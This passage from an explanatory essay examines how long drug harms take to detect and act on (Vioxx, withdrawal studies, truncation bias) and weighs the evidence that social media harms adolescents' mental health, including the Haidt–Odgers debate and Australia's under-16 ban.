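Researchers then ran PRECISION, the kind of trial that Vioxx never had. It reported in 2016 and had randomly assigned 24,081 people with arthritis and a raised risk of heart disease to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen. A heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death occurred in 2.3% of the celecoxib group, 2.5% of the naproxen group and 2.7% of the ibuprofen group. At the trial's moderate doses, which averaged about 209 mg a day, celecoxib was therefore no worse for the heart than the older drugs. However, more than two thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug, which would tend to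 hide any differences. The trial also had no placebo group, so it could not show whether all three drugs were harmful.

By then, better evidence had largely settled the naproxen dispute. In 2013 the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration pooled the results of more than 600 trials. COX-2 drugs raised the risk of major vascular events by about 37% compared with a placebo. High-dose naproxen had a relative risk of 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.27, so it probably prevented at most about a third of such events. That is less than the 40% needed to explain VIGOR, even on the reading most favorable to Merck. High doses of diclofenac, a painkiller that doctors had prescribed for decades, raised the risk about as much as the COX-2 drugs.

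## How long each stage has taken for medicines

Vioxx left the market five years and four months after its release. That was about half the median time to withdrawal for withdrawn drugs launched since 1960, but longer than the median for withdrawn drugs of its own period. Much of the difference between these medians comes from how researchers collect their cases.

### Drugs that left the market

For each of the 462 withdrawn medicines on their list, Onakpoya and colleagues looked for the year of launch, the year somebody first reported the reaction that led to the withdrawal, and the year a country first withdrew the drug.

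| Stage | All 462 drugs: median years (middle half) | Launched after 1960: median years (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The medians for the two stages don't add up to the median for the whole period, because the drugs with the longest delay before a report were often not the ones with the longest delay between report and withdrawal.

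A first report often comes before detection, since one doctor's suspicion seldom justifies an investigation. Onakpoya and colleagues also already knew which reaction mattered when they searched for these reports. So the usual detection delay was probably longer than four years, and the usual delay in acting on a real signal was probably shorter than three, except where a company had withheld earlier evidence. Some of those three years may also have followed a public warning, and would then belong to the reduction delay.

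Drugs whose harms surfaced quickly were not withdrawn any faster once those harms were known. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of establishing cause and to inconsistent regulation. Rawson replied that there was no reason to expect the two intervals to be related, since regulators may act within days on a reaction that took years to recognize, or may reasonably decide that a warning is enough for one that doctors reported early. He is right that the lack of a relationship doesn't by itself show that regulators were slow.

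Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, examined 95 drugs for which deaths were a documented reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death, 12 left in the second year, and 38 took longer. The average delay was 4 years when patients had died at normal doses and 13 years when they had died of overdoses. In the longest case, a doctor reported a death from the sedative phenobarbital in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985.

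Onakpoya and his coauthors suggest that regulators could suspend a drug temporarily when they receive reports of deaths. They cite natalizumab, which was taken off the market after patients died and was later reintroduced with safeguards. A suspension would do patients little harm if the drug had good substitutes, but could lead to deaths if it didn't. In 83% of these withdrawals, the supporting evidence came from case reports.

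Both studies measure the time only until the first country acted. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Some of the 179 may never have been sold anywhere else, as Rawson points out, but others clearly were. Doctors recorded the first death from metamizole, a painkiller, in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden let it return in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and India banned it only in 2013. Experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. European countries withdrew 309 of the 462 drugs and African countries only 63, so many patients waited much longer for a withdrawal than the medians suggest, or are still waiting.

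The gap between countries that share a regulator can be very short. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* (Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2014) compared France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. When at least two of these countries published the same safety letter or withdrawal notice, the median gap between the first and the last was 13 days. But only 20 of the 95 notices appeared in all four countries.

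### Why the delays seem to have shrunk

Rawson split the 462 drugs by launch date and concluded that regulators had become much faster:

| Launched | Drugs | Launch to first report (median years) | First report to withdrawal | Launch to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 20 | 16 | 37 |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

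Much of this fall would have appeared even if nothing had improved. The list ends in 2013, so it could include a drug launched in 2005 only if that drug left the market within about eight years. The data omit every case whose delay runs past the end of the study, a problem statisticians call right truncation.

Suppose half of all dangerous drugs leave the market after 2 years and the other half after 12, and that this pattern never changes. In a study that ends in 2013, drugs launched in the 1990s will have an average delay before withdrawal of 7 years. Drugs launched from 2002 to 2011 will have an average delay of 2 years, because the slower half are still on sale and not yet known to be dangerous.

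By a rough calculation, truncation could produce most of the fall in Rawson's median delays, from 17 years for drugs launched in 1961–1975 to 3 years for those launched in 1991–2013. The calculation assumes that delays have not changed since 1961, that companies have launched dangerous drugs at a steady rate, and that each such drug still on sale has the same chance of withdrawal every year. For the 1961–1975 drugs to show a median of 17 years, the true median would have to be about 30. The list would then show medians of about 12.5 years for 1976–1990 and 6 years for 1991–2013. The actual figures are 6 and 3, so withdrawals probably did get faster as well, especially for drugs launched in 1976–1990.

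It is less clear whether regulators now act faster once somebody has reported a harm. Rawson's median time for that stage falls from 5 years to 1, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall among drugs launched after 1960. Truncation shortens this stage too, so Rawson's medians are weak evidence of improvement.

Truncation also distorts the comparison between quick and slow reports. For a drug launched in 2003, the list could include a withdrawal up to nine years after a first report in 2004, but only up to one year after a first report in 2012. The delay between first report and withdrawal will therefore seem longer for drugs with early reports, which could hide a real tendency for quick reports to lead to quick withdrawals.

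Researchers can correct for truncation if they know how long each case could have been under observation. In *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014) tested a correction on latency, which is also truncated because a database contains only patients who have already fallen ill. In one set of simulations, the true average latency was 20 units of time, and half of all cases took longer to appear than the longest possible observation period. Ignoring truncation gave an estimated average of about 4. With 500 cases, the corrected estimate was almost exactly right. When they applied the correction to 64 French reports of lymphoma in patients taking drugs for arthritis and similar diseases, the estimated average latency rose by at least 58 weeks.

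The correction requires an assumption about the overall pattern of delays, because the data contain no information about delays longer than the longest one observed. Neither Rawson nor Onakpoya and colleagues made such a correction.

### Following every approved drug

Starting with every drug approved in a given period is a better way to avoid truncation. A drug still on sale when the study ends then counts as having lasted at least that long, instead of being left out.

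This design can also show how likely a new drug is to leave the market, which a list of withdrawn drugs cannot. Suppose regulators eventually withdraw 4% of drugs, half of them within ten years. A drug that has been on sale for ten years then has only about a 2% chance of being withdrawn, even though half of all withdrawals come after that point.

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, followed the 548 drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. By 2000, 56 of them (10%) had been withdrawn for safety reasons or had acquired a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. Because many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years, Lasser and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the risk in each year after approval from the drugs still under observation and then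 combines the yearly risks. They estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of acquiring a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years, and a 4% chance of being withdrawn.

Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, and half of all the boxed warnings and withdrawals came within seven. When Lasser and her colleagues later extended the work to 748 drugs approved through 2009, half of the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, according to The Hospitalist. The seven-year figure includes withdrawals and the 12-year figure doesn't, but longer follow-up would also be expected to find later warnings, because a study can count only the warnings issued before it ends.

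The later study, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), also compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law intended to speed up approvals. Over up to 16 years of follow-up, drugs approved before the law had 21.2 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs, compared with 26.7 for those approved after it. The researchers could not establish that faster approval was the cause.

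*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) found that 22 of the 528 drugs approved in Canada in 1990–2009 had left the market by October 2013, at a median of three and a half years after approval. Onakpoya and colleagues got a median of three years when they restricted their own data to the same period, so the ten years in their main result is due more to the inclusion of older drugs than to any difference between countries. Half of Lexchin's 22 drugs had no serious safety warning before withdrawal. For the others, the median time was two and a half years from approval to the warning and 11 months from the warning to withdrawal.

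Between 3.9% and 4.4% of the drugs approved in each five-year period left the Canadian market. Lexchin suggests that neither testing nor monitoring had become more rigorous, but the newer drugs had less time to be withdrawn. A drug approved in 1990 was followed for 23 years, and one approved at the end of 2009 for less than four. Canada took 21 years to withdraw a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin over a risk of cancer. If a drug approved in 2000 had the same problem and took as long to withdraw, it would still have counted as safe when follow-up ended.

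Lexchin's dates allow a fairer comparison over the first three years and nine months after approval, the longest period for which he could follow every drug. Within that time, 1 of the 129 drugs approved in 1990–1994 was withdrawn in Canada, as were 6 of 166 from 1995–1999, 1 of 119 from 2000–2004 and 4 of 114 from 2005–2009. The figures show no trend, but with so few withdrawals only a very large change would have been visible.

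Downing and colleagues used a broader measure, counting withdrawals, new boxed warnings and the FDA's public safety communications for the 222 drugs that the FDA approved in 2001–2010. According to *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, 71 of the drugs had at least one such event by February 2017, and the first came at a median of 4.2 years after approval. Drugs approved shortly before a regulatory deadline had events at almost twice the rate of other drugs. Reviewers may have rushed, or the FDA may tend to take longest over drugs that already look doubtful.

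In 2026, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues extended this work to 560 drugs approved in 2001–2019 (*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*). They asked whether the FDA had become quicker since the 2007 law that led to Sentinel, its system for searching medical records. They followed every drug until the end of 2024, so they could compare the first five years after each drug's approval, which removes the bias in favor of recent drugs.

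| | Approved before the law took effect | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 164 | 396 |
| Safety action within five years | 20.7% | 14.4% |
| Median time to first action, for those drugs | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that the researchers saw the shorter time as a sign that the law had worked, but stressed that their study could not establish cause. But if the FDA had merely become faster at catching the same harms, some actions that used to take six years would now take less than five, and the share of drugs with an action within five years should have risen. That share fell, although this could be chance.

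The FDA probably acted earlier on some drugs after the law, but the drop in the median time to action from 3.1 years to 1.8 overstates how much faster it became. Based on the published quartiles, the FDA acted on about 5% of drugs within two years of approval before the law and at least 7% afterwards. Actions between the second and fifth years became much rarer, which would shorten the median even if no harm came to light any sooner.

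### What counts as a safety event

The share of drugs found to have safety problems depends heavily on what researchers count as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) included ordinary additions to the label's warnings in its count, and found at least one safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs.

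| Study | Drugs | Withdrawn | Any event | Events counted besides withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser | 548, US, 1975–1999 | 2.9% | 10.2% | boxed warnings |
| Lexchin | 528, Canada, 1990–2009 | 4.2% | 4.2% | none |
| Zeitoun | 185, EU, 2001–2010 | 2.7% | 28.6% | safety letters to doctors |
| Downing | 222, US, 2001–2010 | 1.4% | 32.0% | boxed warnings, safety communications |
| Doernberg | 560, US, 2001–2019 | 1.4% | 23.2% | boxed warnings, safety communications |
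| Mooghali | 52 cancer drugs, US, 2011–2020 | 3.8% | 69.2% | boxed warnings, safety communications, other new warnings |

These are raw percentages, and the studies followed their drugs for different lengths of time.

Withdrawals are the clearest event, but *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* criticizes them as a measure because they are rare and can depend on things other than safety. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The makers discontinued 88 of these, often for commercial reasons and sometimes without giving a reason. The maker of the anesthetic thiopental stopped selling it because American prisons were using it in executions. The classification is also uncertain, since Bindel and Seifert list Vioxx among the drugs that the FDA banned, although Merck withdrew it.

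Boxed warnings are more common, but a new one doesn't prove that people were late to recognize a large harm. The harm may be rare, or serious only for a small group of patients. The American rules quoted by Lasser and colleagues allow a boxed warning to be based on animal experiments when there are no clinical data. In Mooghali's study, four of the six cancer drugs that acquired a new boxed warning already had one when the FDA approved them.

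The date of a boxed warning also may not show when the harm was discovered. Lasser and colleagues found that three beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs, received the same warning about stopping treatment suddenly in 1983, 1985 and 1987, while three other beta-blockers had no such warning. Doctors presumably did not discover the danger separately for each drug. In Canada, two drugs received serious safety warnings 20 days after approval, and Lexchin asks whether the regulator already knew of the problems when it approved the drugs.

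Drugs are also sometimes withdrawn for harms that were known before approval. Lasser and colleagues note that alosetron, a bowel drug, had been linked to a dangerous inflammation of the colon before the FDA approved it in February 2000. It left the market that November, but the nine months between approval and withdrawal do not measure how long the harm took to detect.

### Years on sale and numbers of patients

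These delays don't measure how many people took the drugs in the meantime. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of five drugs that left the market in the year to September 1998. Three of the five had been on sale for less than two years. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Unsafe Drugs Were Prescribed More Than One Hundred Million Times* describes a study of 17 drugs that the FDA approved and that left the market between 1993 and 2010. American doctors prescribed them at 112 million office visits, though many of these were probably repeat visits by the same patients.

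Harms can take longer to recognize when a drug has few users, because cases accumulate slowly. Consistent with this, Doernberg and colleagues found that the time to a first safety action was about eight times as long for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, as for other drugs, although the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 28 times). None of the 214 orphan drugs in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* left the market for safety reasons during a median of 6.7 years, which could mean that they were safe or that too few patients had taken them for anyone to notice a problem.

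## Finding a cause without a controlled trial: social media and young people's mental health

Depression, distress and self-harm have become more common among American teenagers since 2012, about when smartphones made social media available to them all day. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media caused a substantial part of the rise. The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers thinks the evidence doesn't support this claim. A trial eventually compared the drug Vioxx with a placebo, but nobody has run a trial in which some children grow up with social media and others without it, so researchers have to combine studies of slightly different questions.

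### Why the cause is hard to establish

Haidt and Rausch (2026) assume in *Social media is harming adolescents* that 90% of Americans aged 10 to 19 use at least one social media platform. The other 10% are a poor comparison group because the reasons a teenager stays off social media, such as strict parents or a lack of friends, may also affect mental health.

Depression is also common, affecting about 25% of American college students according to Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) in *Social Media and Mental Health*. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial would need about 7,500 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 25% to 27%. The background rate also changes for reasons other than social media. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, mention economic conditions, anxiety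 about the climate, and greater awareness of mental illness, which leads to more diagnoses.

Social media companies have the best records of what people see and for how long, but Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain in *Social Media Harm Abatement* that the companies give outsiders very limited access. Most researchers therefore rely on teenagers' estimates of their own use, which are inaccurate. Random errors in these estimates make a real association between use and poor mental health look weaker than it is. But if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use more than happy ones do, the association will look too strong.

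The companies also keep changing their products, so a researcher who follows children for ten years will partly be measuring the effects of versions that no longer exist. And social media may harm people who don't use it. If a girl's friends stop meeting in person because they talk online, she may become lonelier without opening an account, and most studies would count her as unexposed.

### Comparing heavy users with light users

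In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published an analysis of surveys of 355,358 American and British teenagers. These surveys include so many questions that a researcher can define "well-being" and "technology use" in many ways and report whichever gives the most striking result. Orben and Przybylski instead listed every combination of definitions they could defend and looked at the range of results. The British survey allowed 604 million combinations, so they tested about 20,000 of them. In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis, Orben reports that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which she considered probably too small to justify a change in policy.

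According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Teens and Tech*, Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge called the paper impressive but objected that it did not separate social media from other technology, or heavy use by girls from everything else. They and two colleagues published a reply, *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020). The objection is fair, since the analysis included watching television and owning a computer. In the British data, hours of social media use alone explained about 0.9% of the variation.

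A bigger problem is that the share of variation explained is a misleading measure of harm. In VIGOR, patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, but which drug they took explained only about 0.13% of the variation in who had a heart attack. Similarly, if a quarter of girls were heavy users of social media, and 20% of them were depressed compared with 10% of other girls, heavy use would explain only 1.7% of the variation in depression. If heavy use caused this difference, it would cause a fifth of all depression among girls.

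Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one. For girls the relative risk was 2.65. These large differences are compatible with Orben and Przybylski's result.

The stronger objection is that heavy and light users differ in other ways. In Orben's British data, a teenager whose technology use was one standard deviation above average had well-being about 0.068 standard deviations below average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread.) When she adjusted for family income, the mother's mental health, closeness to parents, attitude to school and similar factors, the difference fell to 0.005. But heavy use might itself damage a teenager's relationship with their parents or attitude to school, and adjusting for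 these would then hide some of the harm. The association also disappeared when parents, rather than the teenagers themselves, rated the teenagers' well-being. Perhaps parents don't notice when their children are unhappy, or teenagers in a bad mood answer every question more negatively.

Following the same teenagers over time can show whether heavy use or depression comes first. In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2024) wrote that teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently, and that use does not predict later depression. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't show this. They point to others, including one of 6,595 American adolescents in which heavy use predicted a later increase in symptoms. A large study from Manchester has since found no detectable effect, according to Platformer's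 *What a big study of teens says about social media*. Even if heavy use comes first, something else may cause both. For example, a boy whose parents are separating may use social media heavily in the spring and become depressed in the fall.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another between February 2004 and September 2006, and students needed a college e-mail address to join. Braghieri and colleagues used this staggered rollout to compare students who had access with students who did not yet have it. They had the dates when Facebook opened to 775 colleges and more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that colleges gave their students between 2000 and 2008.

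The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in mental health at colleges that got Facebook with the change at colleges that didn't. Suppose the share of depressed students rises from 20% to 23% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 18% to 19% at one that doesn't. The first rise is 3 points, but 1 of those points would probably have occurred anyway, so the estimated effect is 2 points. Permanent differences between the colleges don't affect the estimate, which matters because Facebook opened first to selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health at the two colleges would have changed by the same amount.

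Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25% of students to 27%. The relative risk is only about 1.08, but that means 20 extra cases per 1,000 students, slightly more than the 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients in the APPROVe trial of Vioxx. A case of depression is usually less serious than a heart attack, but far more people use social media than ever took Vioxx.

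Several other results make the estimate more believable. The effect was larger the longer students had had access to Facebook, and larger among those who might compare themselves unfavorably with others, such as students who lived off campus. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more, which fits what people posted on Facebook then. But only about 37% of the students asked to take the survey responded, and the survey had no question about whether they used Facebook.

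The comparison was possible for less than two years, because nearly every college had access by the end of 2005. The results therefore mostly concern an early version of Facebook. As the statistics blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, it had no feed and no general photo sharing. Today's apps could easily be worse for mental health, or users may have learned to cope with them. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's introduction could explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, but they describe the assumptions behind this figure as relatively strong.

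Other researchers have used the arrival of fast internet connections in the same way. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health afterward, especially among young women. They found one study that reported an improvement, which it attributed mainly to a stronger local economy. But fast internet also brings video games, pornography and streaming, so these studies can't show how much of the harm comes from social media.

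### Paying people to quit

An experiment can remove the differences between users and non-users. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid a random group of American adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept their accounts. Braghieri and colleagues note that the main sample included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to give it up for a month. This excluded anyone who would have demanded more, perhaps because they depended on Facebook most.

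Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott and a larger team ran a similar experiment with Meta's cooperation, on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state 0.06 standard deviations better than those who deactivated it for one week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations, and it seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

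Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, disagree about whether cutting back on social media helps. Haidt and Rausch describe one by the psychologist Chris Ferguson, who pooled 27 studies and found an average improvement of 0.088 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197). He concluded that the experiments undermine the claim that cutting back would improve teenagers' mental health. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025) reanalyzed his data and found an improvement of 0.156 standard deviations when people cut back for longer. Shorter breaks made people feel worse, perhaps because of something like withdrawal. That explanation is plausible, but the reanalysis separated longer breaks from shorter ones after Ferguson had published his result, and a split chosen after seeing the data deserves less trust.

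Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants. Depression improved by 0.19 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.28 and well-being by 0.22. Haidt and Rausch treat this as some of the best evidence that restriction works, but Burnell and colleagues call it only weak support. Two smaller meta-analyses, of ten trials each, also had differing results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) found that symptoms fell when people cut back. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) looked only at people who quit completely and found no significant change in their moods or life satisfaction.

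Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since quitting could relieve anxiety without making anyone more satisfied with life. The larger estimates are probably also too high. The trials that Burnell and colleagues pooled had an average of about 173 participants. A trial that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.42 standard deviations, about twice the pooled estimate. Small trials that get a striking result by luck are easier to publish than those that find nothing. The 2020 experiment had about 200 times as many people as the average trial and found a much smaller effect, though its participants gave up only one platform and could switch to another.

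Experiments that ask people to quit Instagram also have no placebo. Participants know which group they are in, and many will have heard that social media is bad for them, so some of the improvement they report may come from expecting to feel better.

Even small average effects could matter if they applied to everyone. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7% of people score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would drop to about 5.0%, a reduction of roughly a third. If scores rose by 0.06 standard deviations, the effect from the Facebook experiment, the reduction would be about 11%. These calculations assume that everyone improves by the same amount. If the people who improve are mostly those who were already fairly happy, cases of depression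 will fall by much less.

More seriously, a 2026 review of all 40 randomized experiments on restricting social media found that none had included anyone under 16, according to ScienceBlog. Haidt and Rausch think social media does the most damage during puberty, so on their view the experiments have missed the people most at risk. Sceptics can equally say that governments are banning social media for an age group in which nobody has tested the restrictions.

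### What would happen if everyone left at once

Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that even larger experiments could not have settled the dispute. They measure the effects of quitting for a few weeks, while Haidt's claim is about joining as a child and staying for years. A girl who has learned to compare herself with everyone she sees online may not stop after three weeks away. Gilbert (2026) reports in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* on Australian research suggesting that the age when children join matters, although parents who make their children wait may also protect them in other ways.

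Felton's main point is about scale. In the usual experiment, one person quits and nearly all her friends stay. If Y is her depression score, there are two different effects:

effect of quitting alone = Y(she quits, others stay) − Y(everyone stays)

effect of everyone quitting = Y(everyone quits) − Y(everyone stays)

Suppose that using social media adds 1 point to a girl's score, that her classmates' use adds another 3 whether or not she uses it herself, and that being the only one without it adds half a point. Her score would fall by half a point if she quit alone and by 4 points if everyone quit. An experiment in which individual girls quit would correctly measure the half point but miss the other 3.5 points of harm.

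There is some direct evidence for this kind of trap. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues, who asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When students were told to suppose that most others on campus would give it up too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average they would pay for this to happen. The study measured what students want, which may not be what would improve their mental health. Some people may also benefit from others' use of an app. A gay teenager in a small town, for example, might find friends online whom he would lose if everybody left.

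Facebook's arrival at colleges provides a rough check on whether effects on groups are much larger than effects on individuals, because it reached nearly whole campuses at once. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. The estimated harm was 0.085 standard deviations, almost the same as the 0.09 that Allcott's participants gained by quitting alone. If group effects were many times larger, the college estimate should have been larger. The check is weak, though, because the two studies measured different outcomes, and students in 2005 may not have given up much time together for Facebook.

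Felton recommends experiments that assign whole schools, but these experiments would have to be large. Detecting an effect of 0.085 standard deviations takes about 2,200 people in each group if their outcomes are independent, but students at the same school tend to resemble each other. If 2% of the variation in mental health is between schools, and each school supplies 100 students, each group needs roughly three times as many students, or about 65 schools. Many students would also ignore the instruction to stay off social media, which would make the effect even harder to detect.

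In 2026 the British government tested three social media restrictions on teenagers aged 13 to 17: a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and deleting the apps. The UK government's *social media intervention research 2026* (2026) says the study used a small sample and was not designed to show cause. Families found the curfew easiest to keep, and it brought the most consistent reports of better sleep, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*.

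### Australia's under-16 rule

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. This looks like a national version of the experiment Felton wants, but so far most children have stayed on the platforms.

A team led by the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 to study Australia's social media ban for under-16s. Three months after the ban took effect, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, some through fake or borrowed accounts, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. If use by the younger teenagers would have risen in the same way as use by those over 16 without the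 ban, the ban reduced it a little more than the raw figures indicate.

The government's internet regulator, eSafety, got similar results for children aged 10 to 15. More than eight in ten were still using social media, most as often as before, and their parents knew less about it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share with accounts fell from 52% to 42%. Children can use YouTube and some other platforms without an account, which may explain why use fell less than account ownership. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no significant change in their use of AI chatbots, so there is no sign yet that they are switching to those.

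Both studies measured use, not mental health. With so little change in use, an effect on mental health would be almost impossible to find. If quitting improved a child's mental health by 0.2 standard deviations and the rule made 10% of children quit, the average improvement would be 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 39,000 children in each group. If Australian teenagers are no happier in a year's time, that will be very weak evidence about whether social media harms them.

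Better evidence may come from Europe. Britain plans to fully enforce its ban from spring 2027, and several other European countries are preparing similar laws. If the bans start at different times and more children comply than in Australia, researchers could repeat the Facebook study in reverse.

### What Haidt and Odgers disagree about

Haidt and Rausch separate the question of whether social media is safe for adolescents today from the question of whether it caused the rise in mental illness in the 2010s. They think there is overwhelming evidence that it is unsafe, drawn from surveys, studies over time, experiments, the spread of the internet and the companies' internal documents. They argue that most of these methods understate the damage because they miss effects on groups and on children going through puberty. In a survey by Haidt's team, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 27 wished that TikTok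 had never been invented, and 34% said so about Instagram.

Haidt and Rausch also say that the cause of some harms can be identified without statistics. When a stranger uses Snapchat to blackmail a teenager with a sexual image, the cause is clear from that one case, whereas it was unclear whether Vioxx had caused any particular patient's heart attack. They know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents experience harms such as bullying, sexual predation and exposure to graphic violence on the platforms every year.

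Odgers replies that hundreds of researchers have looked for the large effects on mental health that Haidt describes and found small, mixed or no associations. She cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between well-being and the spread of social media. More recent international data also support her. The *World Happiness Report 2026*, as summarized in *happiness and social media* (2026), found that young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe, but that elsewhere their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. Haidt and Rausch point instead to a survey of 15-year-olds in which life satisfaction fell in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. The two results could both be true if adults also became less satisfied, but that would suggest a cause that isn't specific to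 the young.

Odgers is more worried that blaming social media will distract people from the real causes of teenagers' distress. She thinks age limits and phone bans are unlikely to work and might backfire. Australia's results so far fit her prediction that such measures are unlikely to work.

Haidt and Odgers agree on more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Both think teenagers are in crisis and social media platforms need considerable reform. Odgers calls many of Haidt's proposals reasonable, including stricter moderation and designs that take a user's age into account. Their main practical disagreement is over whether to keep children off the platforms altogether.

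On the evidence so far, social media probably makes young people's mental health somewhat worse on average and seriously harms some of them. The evidence that it caused most of the rise in their mental health problems since 2012 is much weaker. The best estimate of its contribution, the 24% from the Facebook study, relies on strong assumptions and on data from an early version of Facebook.

### When the evidence was strong enough to act

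American health authorities reviewed this research in 2023 and 2024 and came to different conclusions. In May 2023 the Surgeon General said there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for young people, and recommended limiting their access. The same month, the American Psychological Association called it neither inherently harmful nor beneficial, and recommended changes to its design. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, and cautioned against strict age limits. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that the three reports shared less than 1% of their sources.

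The conclusions also differ because the Surgeon General asked whether social media had been proven safe, while the National Academies asked whether it had been proven harmful. Regulators ask drug companies for evidence of safety before a drug is released, but no one asked Facebook for such evidence before it launched.

Haidt and Rausch propose the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable answer wins, but their own argument supports a lower one. They say that wrongly restricting social media would do children little harm, while wrongly allowing it would be catastrophic. If the second mistake is five times as bad as the first, a government should act whenever the chance that social media is harmful exceeds one in six. Odgers would dispute how they weigh the harms, since a ban can cut teenagers off from support and draw attention away from other remedies. The argument also depends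 on a ban keeping children off the platforms.

The date at which there was enough evidence therefore depends on what one wanted to do with it:

| Evidence strong enough to | Arguable date | Years after Facebook's release |
|---|---|---|
| investigate the harm | 2017 at the latest | 13 |
| restrict children's access, on Haidt's view | November 2022 to May 2023 | about 19 |
| reform the platforms, on Odgers's view | March 2024 at the latest | 20 |
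| ban under-16s, on Odgers's view | not yet | more than 22 |

In 2017 Twenge publicly linked the rise in teenage distress to smartphones and social media, which was enough of a signal to justify investigation. The Facebook study appeared in November 2022 and the Surgeon General's warning six months later. Odgers's date is the latest possible one, because she could have made the same case for reform years earlier. Her case rests on how much time young people spend on the platforms and doesn't require proof that they cause depression. Each delay is eight years shorter if measured from 2012, when teenagers began to carry social media everywhere, instead of 2004.

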